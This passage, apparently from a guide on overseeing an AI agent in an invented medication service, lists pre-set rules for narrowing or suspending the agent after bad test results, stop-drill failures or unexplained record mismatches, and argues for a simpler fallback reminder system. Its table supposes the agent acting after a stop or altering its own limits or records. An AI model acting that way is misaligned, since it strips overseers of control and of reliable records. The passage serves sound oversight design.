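The managers should decide what each result will lead to before they see it, because afterwards it is tempting to explain a bad one away. Rules for widening the agent's scope require a long good record, but a single bad result can justify narrowing it. For the invented service, with equally invented thresholds, the rules might be:

| Result | Response |
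|---|---|
| The lower end of the interval for planted errors is below 70% | Narrow: the agent no longer prepares orders for the most dangerous medicines, until a new test succeeds |
| Nurses miss half of one kind of error | Narrow: the agent loses that kind of action, or software blocks the error |
| Urgent alerts wait more than five minutes on two nights in a month | Narrow: fewer tasks for the agent at night |
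| The agent fails to escalate a case that could have caused serious harm | Narrow: similar actions need approval first |
| A stop drill fails | Suspend every function that depends on that stop, until staff repeat the drill successfully |
| The agent's records disagree with the pharmacy's and nobody can explain why | Suspend orders |
| The agent acts after a stop, or changes its own limits or records | Suspend the whole agent |

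Catching 40 of 50 planted errors is not good enough by the first rule, because the lower end of the interval is 67%, even though the 80% rate looks acceptable. The managers could give the nurses fewer orders to review or easier access to the original documents and then test again, since asking the nurses to concentrate harder would probably not be enough.

If the managers suspend the whole agent, separate, simpler software should send the medicine reminders from the last list a nurse confirmed. The service needs to keep that software running and include it in the drills. Otherwise the managers may leave a faulty agent running because they have no other way to remind 200 people to take their medicines.
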